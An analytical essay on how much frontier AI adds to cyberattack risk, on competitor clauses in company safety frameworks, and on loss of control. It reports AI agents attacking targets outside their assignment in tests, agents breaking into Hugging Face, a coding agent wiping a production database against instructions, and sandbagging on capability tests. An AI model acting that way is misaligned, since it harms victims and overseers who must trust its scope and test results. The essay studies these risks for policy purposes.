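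Measurements of cyberattacks are still incomplete, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims who fear for their reputation may keep quiet. Estimates also vary between sources and from year to year. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs, put the average ransom payment at about $550,000 in early 2025, while the security company CrowdStrike put it at $2.73 million for 2024. In the managers' survey, the average cost of recovering from an attack fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025, to $1.53 million.

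The recorded losses also do not measure how much harm society tolerates. Society has accepted the free circulation of hacking tools, which account for an unknown part of the $813 million in ransoms, but it has not accepted the ransoms themselves.

### SaferAI's risk model

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has built the most detailed public calculation of how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that they first applied their six-step method to cyberattack because AI was already raising the risk there and the damage can be counted in money.

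1. Choose scenarios by combining kinds of attacker, target and attack, and keep the realistic ones. The cyber study has nine, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a major state.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate these factors for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI.
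4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. The researchers used two benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real flaws from bug bounty programmes.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw a value for each factor at random from the experts' ranges, multiply the values, and repeat this many times to get a range of totals.

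The scenario they worked out most fully is ransomware against small and medium-sized firms by organised groups of about ten people. Without AI, their most likely values give

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

That is 2,000 attempts and 128 successes. Ransom accounts for only about a fifth of the damage. The rest is recovery costs, including lost business, so victims lose several times what the criminals earn.

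These inputs are rough. Murray and colleagues arrived at 10 groups by starting with about 700 known or presumed ransomware crews and reducing the number by a series of assumed fractions. They thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 40. To check the result, they scaled the ransom income in their scenario up to the whole ransomware trade and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million traced in 2024. No such check is possible for a deliberate pandemic, because nobody has started one. The researchers also tested their review process by slipping three false numbers into a set of twelve. The security expert who reviewed the set objected to all three, which is reassuring, although this was only one expert.

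To see how AI enters the product, suppose it raises every factor by a fifth. The right-hand column below is invented.

| Factor | Without AI (Murray and colleagues) | With AI (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 240 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Damage per success | $0.8m | $0.96m |
| Successes per year | 128 | 221 |
| Total damage per year | $102m | $212m |

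Together, four modest increases more than double the damage, and the marginal risk is about $110 million a year. An evaluation that measured only the chance of success would show an increase of a fifth and miss most of the effect. The factors may also increase one another, since better odds could attract more groups. SaferAI's model does not yet include this interaction.

With the AI models of October 2025, Murray and colleagues obtained a most likely total of about $103 million, with a 5 to 95 percent range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. For a hypothetical model able to solve every task in both benchmarks, the most likely total rose to about $196 million. The $1 million difference between the $102 million baseline and the $103 million estimate does not measure what AI adds, because the baseline is a product of most likely values, while the estimate is the peak of a lopsided distribution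 whose average is far higher.

These totals also come from simulated experts, five characters played by a language model. Nine of the 43 human specialists the researchers approached worked through the same scenario and expected much larger increases, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The other eight scenarios have no human estimates of AI's effect. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that the AI of 2025 made attackers less dangerous. The researchers traced this partly to an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average.

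Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and that seems right. The structure is more useful than the totals, because a regulator can use it to see which four things to find out and because its predictions can be tested. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures do not move, that would be strong evidence against the model. A tenfold rise would be hard to miss, but a rise of a fifth, or even a doubling in one scenario, could easily go unnoticed in figures that already halve from one year to the next.

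### The tests of 2026

The models behind those estimates are now old. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated network attack. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later saved version finished it in 6 of 10.

The improvement itself is uncertain, because ten attempts are few. If the two versions were equally able, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance in about 37 percent of such comparisons. That the attack can be finished at all is a firmer result, and it bears on the argument that long chains of steps protect us. In the biological example, seven steps at even odds left an attacker with less than a 1 percent chance. If we treat the 32 steps as equal and independent, the two completion rates imply

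0.963³² ≈ 0.30 and 0.984³² ≈ 0.60

Raising the reliability of each step from about 96 to 98 percent is enough to double the rate of complete attacks. Software can also easily try again. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 83 percent.

On a real network, however, a failed try may alert the owner, and the next would then face a changed defence. A simulated range, a practice network built for testing, cannot settle whether this would happen. In SaferAI's terms, a range informs the chance of success, and only for networks that resemble it. It does not show how many criminals will obtain the model, how often they will use it, whether the developer's safeguards will stop them, or what a victim will lose. A score of 6 in 10 cannot replace the 6.4 percent in the product above, because the 6.4 percent describes real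 criminals facing many different firms.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. In one, a Chinese state-sponsored group let AI carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. In the other, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations within a month and demanded up to $500,000. In SaferAI's baseline, a practised group of ten succeeds about 13 times in a year. The comparison is rough, because the crimes were of different kinds and Anthropic reported a striking case rather than an average one. Still, real attackers have used AI to do what once took a team, though we don't yet know how much this has increased total losses worldwide.

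OpenAI's safety framework has two upper levels for cyber capability, which Jackson and colleagues list alongside those of other companies. A model is "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated that model as High, as a precaution. About seven months later, *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level.

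The reclassification is based on a capability threshold, so it is not an estimate of losses. Jackson and colleagues criticise company thresholds in general for being weakly connected to evidence and to specific threats. But a company has commercial reasons to avoid calling its own product critically dangerous, so its admission is more credible than a denial would be.

A conventional hacking tool does not choose its own targets, so the danger of AI attacking targets nobody asked it to attack needs a different comparison. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that an early version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. The same danger appeared outside the laboratory in July, when OpenAI's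 agents broke into Hugging Face.

### A tool or a hired hacker?

Several companies set thresholds by comparing a model with existing sources of help. Amazon's threshold requires uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so a model that only matches Metasploit would not cross it. Magic, a smaller developer, asks among other things whether a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to discover unknown flaws. Meta asks whether a model could complete certain attacks for much less than criminals charge for them on the black market.

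Meta's benchmark is a sensible baseline, because a model that costs more than hiring criminal hackers adds little risk. But it would be a poor measure of how much risk people accept. Nobody has agreed to tolerate hackers for hire, so a developer cannot justify selling its model on the grounds that criminals already offer the same service.

Legal hacking tools are the better comparison, and for some models they support the consistency objection well. If a model explains a published flaw or helps a tester run familiar software, its help is close to what anyone can already download. A government that restricted such a model but not the software would need a reason other than the model's novelty.

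A model that can finish a 32-step attack is harder to compare with a tool. Metasploit requires a user who knows what to do with it, and governments have been able to leave it in free circulation partly because that knowledge takes time to acquire. The model supplies that knowledge too. Its closest legal counterpart is the penetration tester, who may legally attack a network only with its owner's consent. Treating the model the same way would mean checking who the customer is and whether the target's owner has agreed, as a testing firm does before it starts work.

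OpenAI went some way towards this when it released Astra, giving the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and having the public version refuse advanced requests. Existing software already automates parts of an attack, so the difference between a tool and a tester is one of degree, and the exact line is debatable. But OpenAI itself describes Astra as able to work without human intervention, which puts it on the tester's side of that line.

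### How much evidence should come first?

In December 2024, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, turned the consistency objection into a rule about evidence. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, he argued that policymakers should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He complained that the discussion so far rested mostly on research questions and hypotheticals.

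Casado was right to ask about marginal risk, because that is the risk a restriction on AI could reduce, and existing computer systems are the natural baseline for cyberattack. His rule also puts the burden of proof on the regulator who wants a change, which is where Huber thought it usually lies for old risks. The difficulty is the word "once", because the rule leaves open who must produce the understanding and what happens until then.

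In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied to Casado and others that too high a standard of evidence can prevent that evidence from being produced. Companies decide which failures to disclose. They may also have a reason not to write dangers down, since an opposing lawyer could later show the document to a jury. The paper quotes legal guidance that warns engineers of this risk. If the law requires no records until somebody has proved harm, and the proof depends on those records, proving harm could take a very long time.

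Casper and colleagues resolve this by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding a release. Process rules govern how developers go about it, for example by requiring them to register a powerful model, assess its risks, allow outside testing or report incidents. Casper and colleagues concede that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules would improve understanding. They list 15 process rules, beginning with the creation of government institutes that research risks and evaluate systems.

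Process rules cost money. Huber's pesticide maker gave up a safe product because the tests cost more than the profit, and paperwork requirements can have the same effect on a small AI company. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible without measuring it. Their proposals mostly concern frontier systems, whose developers can afford the work, and registration, unlike Huber's screening, does not require permission to proceed. They also compare today's calls for more evidence with the delaying tactics of tobacco companies. That history is a good reason to check who profits from delay, but it does not show that Casado's standard is wrong.

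The results of 2026 challenge Casado's description of the evidence more than they challenge his principle. When he wrote, the best public models solved only a small share of realistic tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months later, scored 5 percent on BountyBench. Since then, models have completed long simulated attacks, criminals and spies have used AI in real ones, and a leading developer has declared its own product critically capable, so it would be hard to call all of this hypothetical now.

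Casado's condition is still unmet, because nobody knows the marginal risk in dollars. The widest published range for a single scenario spans a factor of about 200. If his rule requires a dollar figure, it still forbids any new restriction on Astra, even though its maker considers it too dangerous to offer the public without safeguards. A rule that leads to the same decision before and after such a change in the evidence is too blunt to guide policy.

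The comparison mostly supports Casper and colleagues. The clearest results came from a government institute that Britain set up without waiting for proof of losses, and institutes of that kind come first on their list. But Anthropic chose to publish the two campaigns it uncovered in 2025, so some evidence can appear without a rule requiring it. Evidence about losses is still missing: how often attackers use AI, whether attacks succeeded because of it, and what the victims paid. Voluntary reports have not provided this evidence, but a duty to report AI-assisted attacks and their costs might. The case for process rules is therefore strongest for those that collect loss data, which Casado would also need for his own test.

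### Does AI help defenders more?

Huber's argument about substitutes is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A model that can find a software flaw for a criminal can also find it for the company that wrote the software, which can then fix it. If AI replaces slower and less thorough human checks, restricting AI could leave more flaws unfixed and more people exposed to attack.

There is little evidence on whether defenders gain more than attackers, and SaferAI's model does not answer the question. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' responses because they understood that attackers usually adopt new technology faster, but they took this assumption from other work and did not test it. BountyBench includes tasks in which a model must repair a flaw, yet the study uses its scores only to estimate what attackers gain. The totals therefore assume that criminals get better tools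 and their victims do not respond.

Yearly ransomware figures also don't show whether AI is helping attackers, helping defenders or making little difference. Ransom payments fell by about 36 percent in 2024, while AI was spreading, but the fall may have had other causes, since police disrupted LockBit that year and more victims refused to pay. In early 2025 the security company Check Point reported a 126 percent rise in ransomware attacks. All these figures come from before the models of 2026.

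In the invented example, raising every factor by a fifth brought total damage to $212 million. If the groups, attempts and damage per success stayed at their higher levels, defenders would have to cut the chance of success from 7.7 to 3.7 percent to bring the total back to $102 million, its level before AI. That means stopping about half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. This target is demanding but not absurd, since a single repair can protect every user of a program at once.

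However, the repair protects only those who install it. Acrylonitrile bottles would have replaced glass ones on the shelf, whereas releasing a model to everyone gives attackers and defenders the same product on the same day. The displacement argument is therefore strongest for giving software makers access first, so that they can find and fix flaws before criminals have the same help. It is weaker for an unrestricted release, where the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders act faster. The small firms in SaferAI's scenario are then at a disadvantage because they seldom write the software they depend on, so they have to wait for someone else to fix it and then remember to install the fix.

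## Company safety frameworks that compare a model with its competitors

Most leading AI developers publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. Some of these frameworks apply the consistency objection by comparing the company's model with a competitor's. If the competitor's model is poorly protected, the company may relax its own safeguards.

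In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with published frameworks. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft says only that it considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models anyone can download. Google DeepMind may lower its recommended security levels when a model adds little to what public models with weaker security can already do. OpenAI and Anthropic went further and explained when and why they might lower their safeguards.

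### The clauses and their later versions

In April 2025 OpenAI added a section headed "Marginal risk" to its *Preparedness Framework*. It applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. The first version of the framework, from 2023, had no such provision. OpenAI may now lower its own safeguards in the relevant area if it rigorously confirms what the other developer has done, judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announces the change, and stays more protective than the other developer while sharing information to prove it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk, would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one.

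METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the definitions of the two capability levels. High capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capabilities create a new route "with no ready precedent". This difference is close to the distinction between a new source of an old hazard and a new class of hazard, yet the competitor clause treats both levels alike.

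In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

Anthropic's exception was much narrower at first. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with government. In October 2024 the company widened the exception. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, because Anthropic's share of the added risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

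In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says Anthropic cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The old clause was an exception to a promise to keep the risk from Anthropic's models acceptable, and the new policy makes no such promise, so the exception is unnecessary.

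An appendix contains commitments that depend on competitors. Most of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or whose help with research doubles the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match their precautions, and delay if necessary. But Anthropic does not commit to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, the situation the old clause addressed. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and had already clarified in April that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026).

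The new policy is stricter about disclosure and requires Anthropic to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must all approve the decision.

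These rules may soon matter. METR's reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the research threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build. Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything, because its commitments also depend on what its competitors have.

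Meta's February 2025 framework builds the comparison with other models into its definition of danger, so it needs no separate clause about lowering safeguards. A model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, one that would not happen without that particular model. METR still quoted this definition in December 2025. Read literally, it means that if two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model is critical, since the attack could have happened with the other. Meta would then have no relaxation of safeguards to announce, whereas OpenAI has to announce when it relaxes its own. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

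They also describe a legal case that shows the problem with this reasoning. A worker works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for the death.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

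A competitor's model can be used for comparison only if the baseline includes it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) defines a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

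A single framework can compare a model with both a past baseline and current competitors. OpenAI's High threshold for biology measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, but its competitor clause measures risk against models available now. A model can therefore meet the High threshold and still qualify for weaker safeguards. Anthropic compares the help a model gives with novel weapons to a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, but it may also defend a release by pointing to the risk from current competitors.

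A post-AI baseline shows what one more release would change, so it is the right baseline for deciding whether withholding that release would prevent any harm. Reflection used this baseline when it compared Beam with Kimi K3. A pre-AI baseline shows how much risk AI has added in total, which a series of comparisons between one model and the next can hide.

Suppose that the yearly risk of some attack was 1 in 1,000 before AI. Developers then release ten models, and each raises the risk by 10 percent over its level just before. After the tenth release, the risk is

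0.001 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.0026

or about 2.6 times what it was.

| Release | Risk per 1,000 | Added since the previous release | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2nd | 1.21 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 3rd | 1.33 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 5th | 1.61 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| 10th | 2.59 | 0.24 | 1.59 |

Stating each increase in absolute terms, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, does not stop risk from accumulating. If a regulator let each release add at most 0.3 in 1,000 to the risk from its predecessors, all ten releases would pass, and the first to fail would be a thirteenth. If the limit applied instead to the total risk added since before AI, the third release would exceed it.

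Competition shortens the time this takes. Five companies that each release two models a year would take all ten steps in a year. A company could also divide a large step into smaller ones, since three increases of a little over 9 percent compound to 30 percent.

The 10 percent figure is invented, and some releases may add no risk or even reduce it by helping defenders. Alaga and Chen do not reject post-AI baselines, but they recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A single company would struggle to reduce the total because it cannot withdraw a competitor's model, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

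European transport regulation avoids this problem with a comparative rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". As Williams and colleagues describe it, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The first of the ten releases would fail that test. Repeated use of GAMAB can keep a system's risk steady or lower it, whereas repeated use of a competitor clause can lower every company's standards towards those of the least careful one. Huber's argument about substitutes also applies to a new signalling system, because it normally replaces an old one, but a new AI model usually joins the models already in use.

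Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They find a closer parallel in biology. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, while work on a new pathogen is harder to justify. But regulators supervise those laboratories strictly, and a laboratory cannot relax its precautions just because it believes another has done so.

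### Does restraint by one company help?

The companies argue that if an equally capable model is available without safeguards, strict safeguards on their own model do little to reduce the total risk. They do not argue that a competitor's carelessness makes their own fair. That argument would fail because society has not accepted the risk from the competitor's unguarded model.

Anthropic also argues in its 2026 policy that if one developer paused to improve safety while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Williams and colleagues suspect that cost also matters because safeguards take time and money, though no framework mentions cost. They note that restraint can also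 bring some benefit, because a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

Even if the argument about effects is right in principle, a company must show three things before acting on it: that the competitor's model has the dangerous ability, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably show any of these. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was not certain whether its own model had crossed a threshold, and it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It would know much less about a competitor's model. Some safeguards are also confidential or invisible from outside, so a company that sees none may wrongly conclude that none exist, especially since commercial pressure gives it a motive to do so.

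Williams and colleagues also warn of a race to the bottom, in which one careless developer causes the others to lower their safeguards. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to, which limits how far such a race could go. If every company kept such a promise, none would fall below the careless developer, but that developer's safeguards would still determine how far the others could lower theirs.

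Another weakness of Anthropic's argument about pace is that every developer can use it. If three companies each continue because the other two will, all three continue, even if each would prefer that everyone stop. In its appendix, Anthropic tries to avoid this by committing to be cautious if its competitors are. This could work if each company would rather stop once it is sure that the others will, and a company whose own staff might die in a catastrophe has some reason to prefer that. But the offer to match competitors requires strong evidence about all of those at the same level, so one secretive or careless developer is enough to suspend it. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether a commitment applies.

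GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* nevertheless judged it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both judgements are reasonable. A promise with a broad exception may give the public more confidence than it deserves, but removing the promise also removes a standard critics could hold the company to.

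On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to improve safety. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* described it as a postponement of pre-training, usually the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted it. Anthropic's newly listed shares rose 8 percent, according to Financial Times figures that HuffPost Greece quoted. A brief rise in a share price is weak evidence about the financial effect of restraint, but it gives no sign that investors punished the company. Whether the delay lowers the total risk depends partly on what competitors do in the meantime.

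### One unguarded model or two

The companies' argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one unguarded model. Suppose an attack has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, and help from such a model raises it to 2 in 1,000. If every attacker already uses that model, a second one of equal ability does not raise the probability further.

That conclusion holds only if attackers know that the first model can help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from combining the two models. Williams and colleagues, who set out these conditions, call the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. If attackers responsible for only 60 percent of the risk know about the first model and can use it, the probability rises from 1 to 1.6 in 1,000. If a better-known company then drops its safeguards and its model reaches the remaining attackers, the probability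 rises to 2 in 1,000. The second model adds 0.4 in 1,000, two-thirds as much as the first.

Accidents do not level off in this way. If a model gives dangerous health advice, each additional user is another person it may harm, even if a competitor's model gives equally bad advice to somebody else.

Loss of control can also begin without an attacker who goes looking for the least protected model. Suppose that two developers each carry an independent 1 percent chance of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one of them does so is

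1 − 0.99² = 0.0199

or 1.99 percent. The second developer adds 0.99 percentage points, almost the whole of its own risk, even if its safeguards are exactly as good as its competitor's. With ten such developers the total would be about 9.6 percent, and the tenth would still add 0.91 points.

Real developers are not fully independent, and the result changes considerably with how they affect one another. All the figures below are invented.

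| Assumption | Risk with one developer | Risk with two | Added by the second (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1% each | 1% | 1.99% | 0.99 |
| Half of each developer's 1% comes from a shared flaw | 1% | 1.50% | 0.50 |
| All of each developer's 1% comes from a shared flaw | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Independent, 99% each | 99% | 99.99% | 0.99 |
| Competition raises each developer's risk to 1.5% | 1% | 2.98% | 1.98 |
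| The second developer's safety research lowers each risk to 0.4% | 1% | 0.80% | −0.20 |

A shared flaw is plausible because developers build their models by similar methods. If a common training method produces models that resist correction, it may do so at every company that uses it, much as a faulty part can ground every aircraft of the same design. A second developer would then add less risk than the simple calculation suggests, though it may still add some, since companies also make their own mistakes.

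The row with 99 percent shows why nobody should judge a developer by its added risk alone. The second developer adds only 0.99 percentage points there because disaster was already almost certain without it. It adds the same amount when each developer's risk is 1 percent, so a company could accurately call its contribution small in either case. Anthropic's duty to acknowledge high absolute risk partly protects against this, although the company makes the estimate itself.

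A second developer can add more risk than its own risk estimate suggests, because competition gives both companies a reason to hurry. Williams and colleagues also imagine escaped models exchanging code or amplifying each other's harmful behaviour, in which case two failures would do more than twice the harm of one.

The last row is the most favourable to the companies. If a careful developer's research makes everyone's models safer, its presence could reduce the total risk even though its own models carry some. That benefit supports doing the research, but it would justify weaker safeguards only if the company could not stay at the frontier without weakening them. In its argument about pace, Anthropic assumes that this could happen but leaves open how large the benefit is.

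OpenAI's framework covers biology, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, and its competitor clause applies to all three. The clause requires that the overall risk not meaningfully increase, which should be harder to show in some areas than in others. A developer whose model helps with a known weapon might sometimes meet this condition, if attackers already had an equally good source of help. If a model's operators might be unable to stop it, the developer would have to show that its own risk and its competitor's come almost entirely from the same flaw, but a developer that could identify the flaw that precisely would do better to fix it.

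## Loss of control: setting a tolerance without a baseline

Some dangers from AI can be compared with a baseline, such as a virology course, a free hacking tool or a competitor's model. A baseline is much harder to find for a model that its operators cannot stop. Some researchers conclude that loss of control is a new class of hazard, while others see an old kind of failure under a new name. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what "loss of control" means, since people use the phrase for events as different as an unwanted purchase and human extinction.

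### What counts as losing control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. They focused on two that came from wide consultation. The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control." The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a broader definition, which covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model." One coding agent wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. That could count as loss of control under the European definition, because nobody had reliably directed the agent, but it would not under the report's, because the agent was easy to stop.

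Definitions also differ on how capable the AI must be. Some researchers reserve "loss of control" for AI that is more intelligent than people, whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine." Some definitions concern control and others oversight. These differ because an operator who has stopped watching a system may still be able to switch it off.

Older industries also use the phrase "loss of control", but for different things. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. Nuclear regulators use it for both a runaway chain reaction and a missing radioactive source. In the car industry it can mean a skid, and in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data. Stix and colleagues concluded that none of these uses gives a ready definition for AI, because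 other sectors have not dealt with a system that might itself drive the loss of control.

They then searched 130 works for detailed descriptions of a loss of control and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage, and the estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. On this basis they proposed three degrees of loss of control.

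| Degree | What it covers | Example | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Damage below about $1.4 billion, easy to contain | An agent buys a product when its user asked only for the cheapest price | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and recovery is slow | 8 |
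| Strict loss of control | The worst possible damage, and permanent | Human extinction | 4 |

The $1.4 billion boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation.

The degrees are meant to combine severity with persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. But the researchers used the same economic estimate for both, so their chart cannot separate a costly but brief disaster from a less costly one that lasts for years. They argue that deviation should not count as loss of control, since no concrete scenario fell below the boundary. That is weak evidence, because people who write about AI disasters have little reason to describe a minor one. The researchers also leave out gradual disempowerment, in which people survive but slowly lose their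 influence over events.

The degrees are still useful for setting a tolerance, because a baseline becomes harder to find as severity increases. Faulty software deleted databases long before AI agents did, and companies already decide how much of this they will tolerate. A bounded loss of control may resemble the imagined attack on the water company, where the regulator had a limit for the outage but not for an agent that nobody could stop. There is no earlier event of any kind to compare with the strict degree.

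### The case for a new class

The baseline step in SaferAI's method for assessing cyberattack risk has no direct equivalent for loss of control, because a world without advanced AI contains no AI systems that escape correction. A regulator would have to estimate the whole risk from scratch.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) compare AI with medicine to explain why that estimate is so hard. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will harm the liver, but knows what liver damage looks like and what it costs. With frontier AI, even the list of possible disasters is incomplete. The paper divides disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An estimate from past experience covers only the first group.

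Years without a disaster are also weak evidence of safety. If an event has probability p each year, the chance of n quiet years in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which falls to 5 percent only when n reaches about 3/p. To show from experience alone that a risk is below 1 in a million a year, people would have to watch for about three million years.

Insurers have a partial answer to this problem. The US government asks them to estimate their losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI, in which one team writes detailed disaster scenarios and separate underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The exercise could weaken some fears as well as confirm others, since a vague story may look less plausible when every step is written out. But the underwriters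 would have far less information than insurers in the Atlanta exercise, who know how bombs work, how caesium spreads and what the buildings are worth.

A second argument for a new class, that there may be no human culprit to deter, applies to the AI system but not to the people who built it. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) assigned the main responsibility for most AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Similarly, the law can hold a dam's owner responsible for a failure nobody intended. Liability breaks down only at the strict degree of loss of control, where no company could pay the damages and no court would be left to award them.

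Irreversibility is a stronger argument, though it too applies mainly to the strict degree. Regulators could not write better rules after an extinction, as they often have after other disasters. For example, the United States first introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures that decade, as Behrens and Özcan point out in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*.

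The feature with the least precedent is that an AI system may undermine its own assessment. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, observe that in mature fields "the system being assessed cannot actively subvert the assessment itself." A capable model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, so a poor score does not prove that the model lacks the ability. The three belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that building artificial superintelligence now would most likely end in disaster, but the point about assessment does not depend on that belief.

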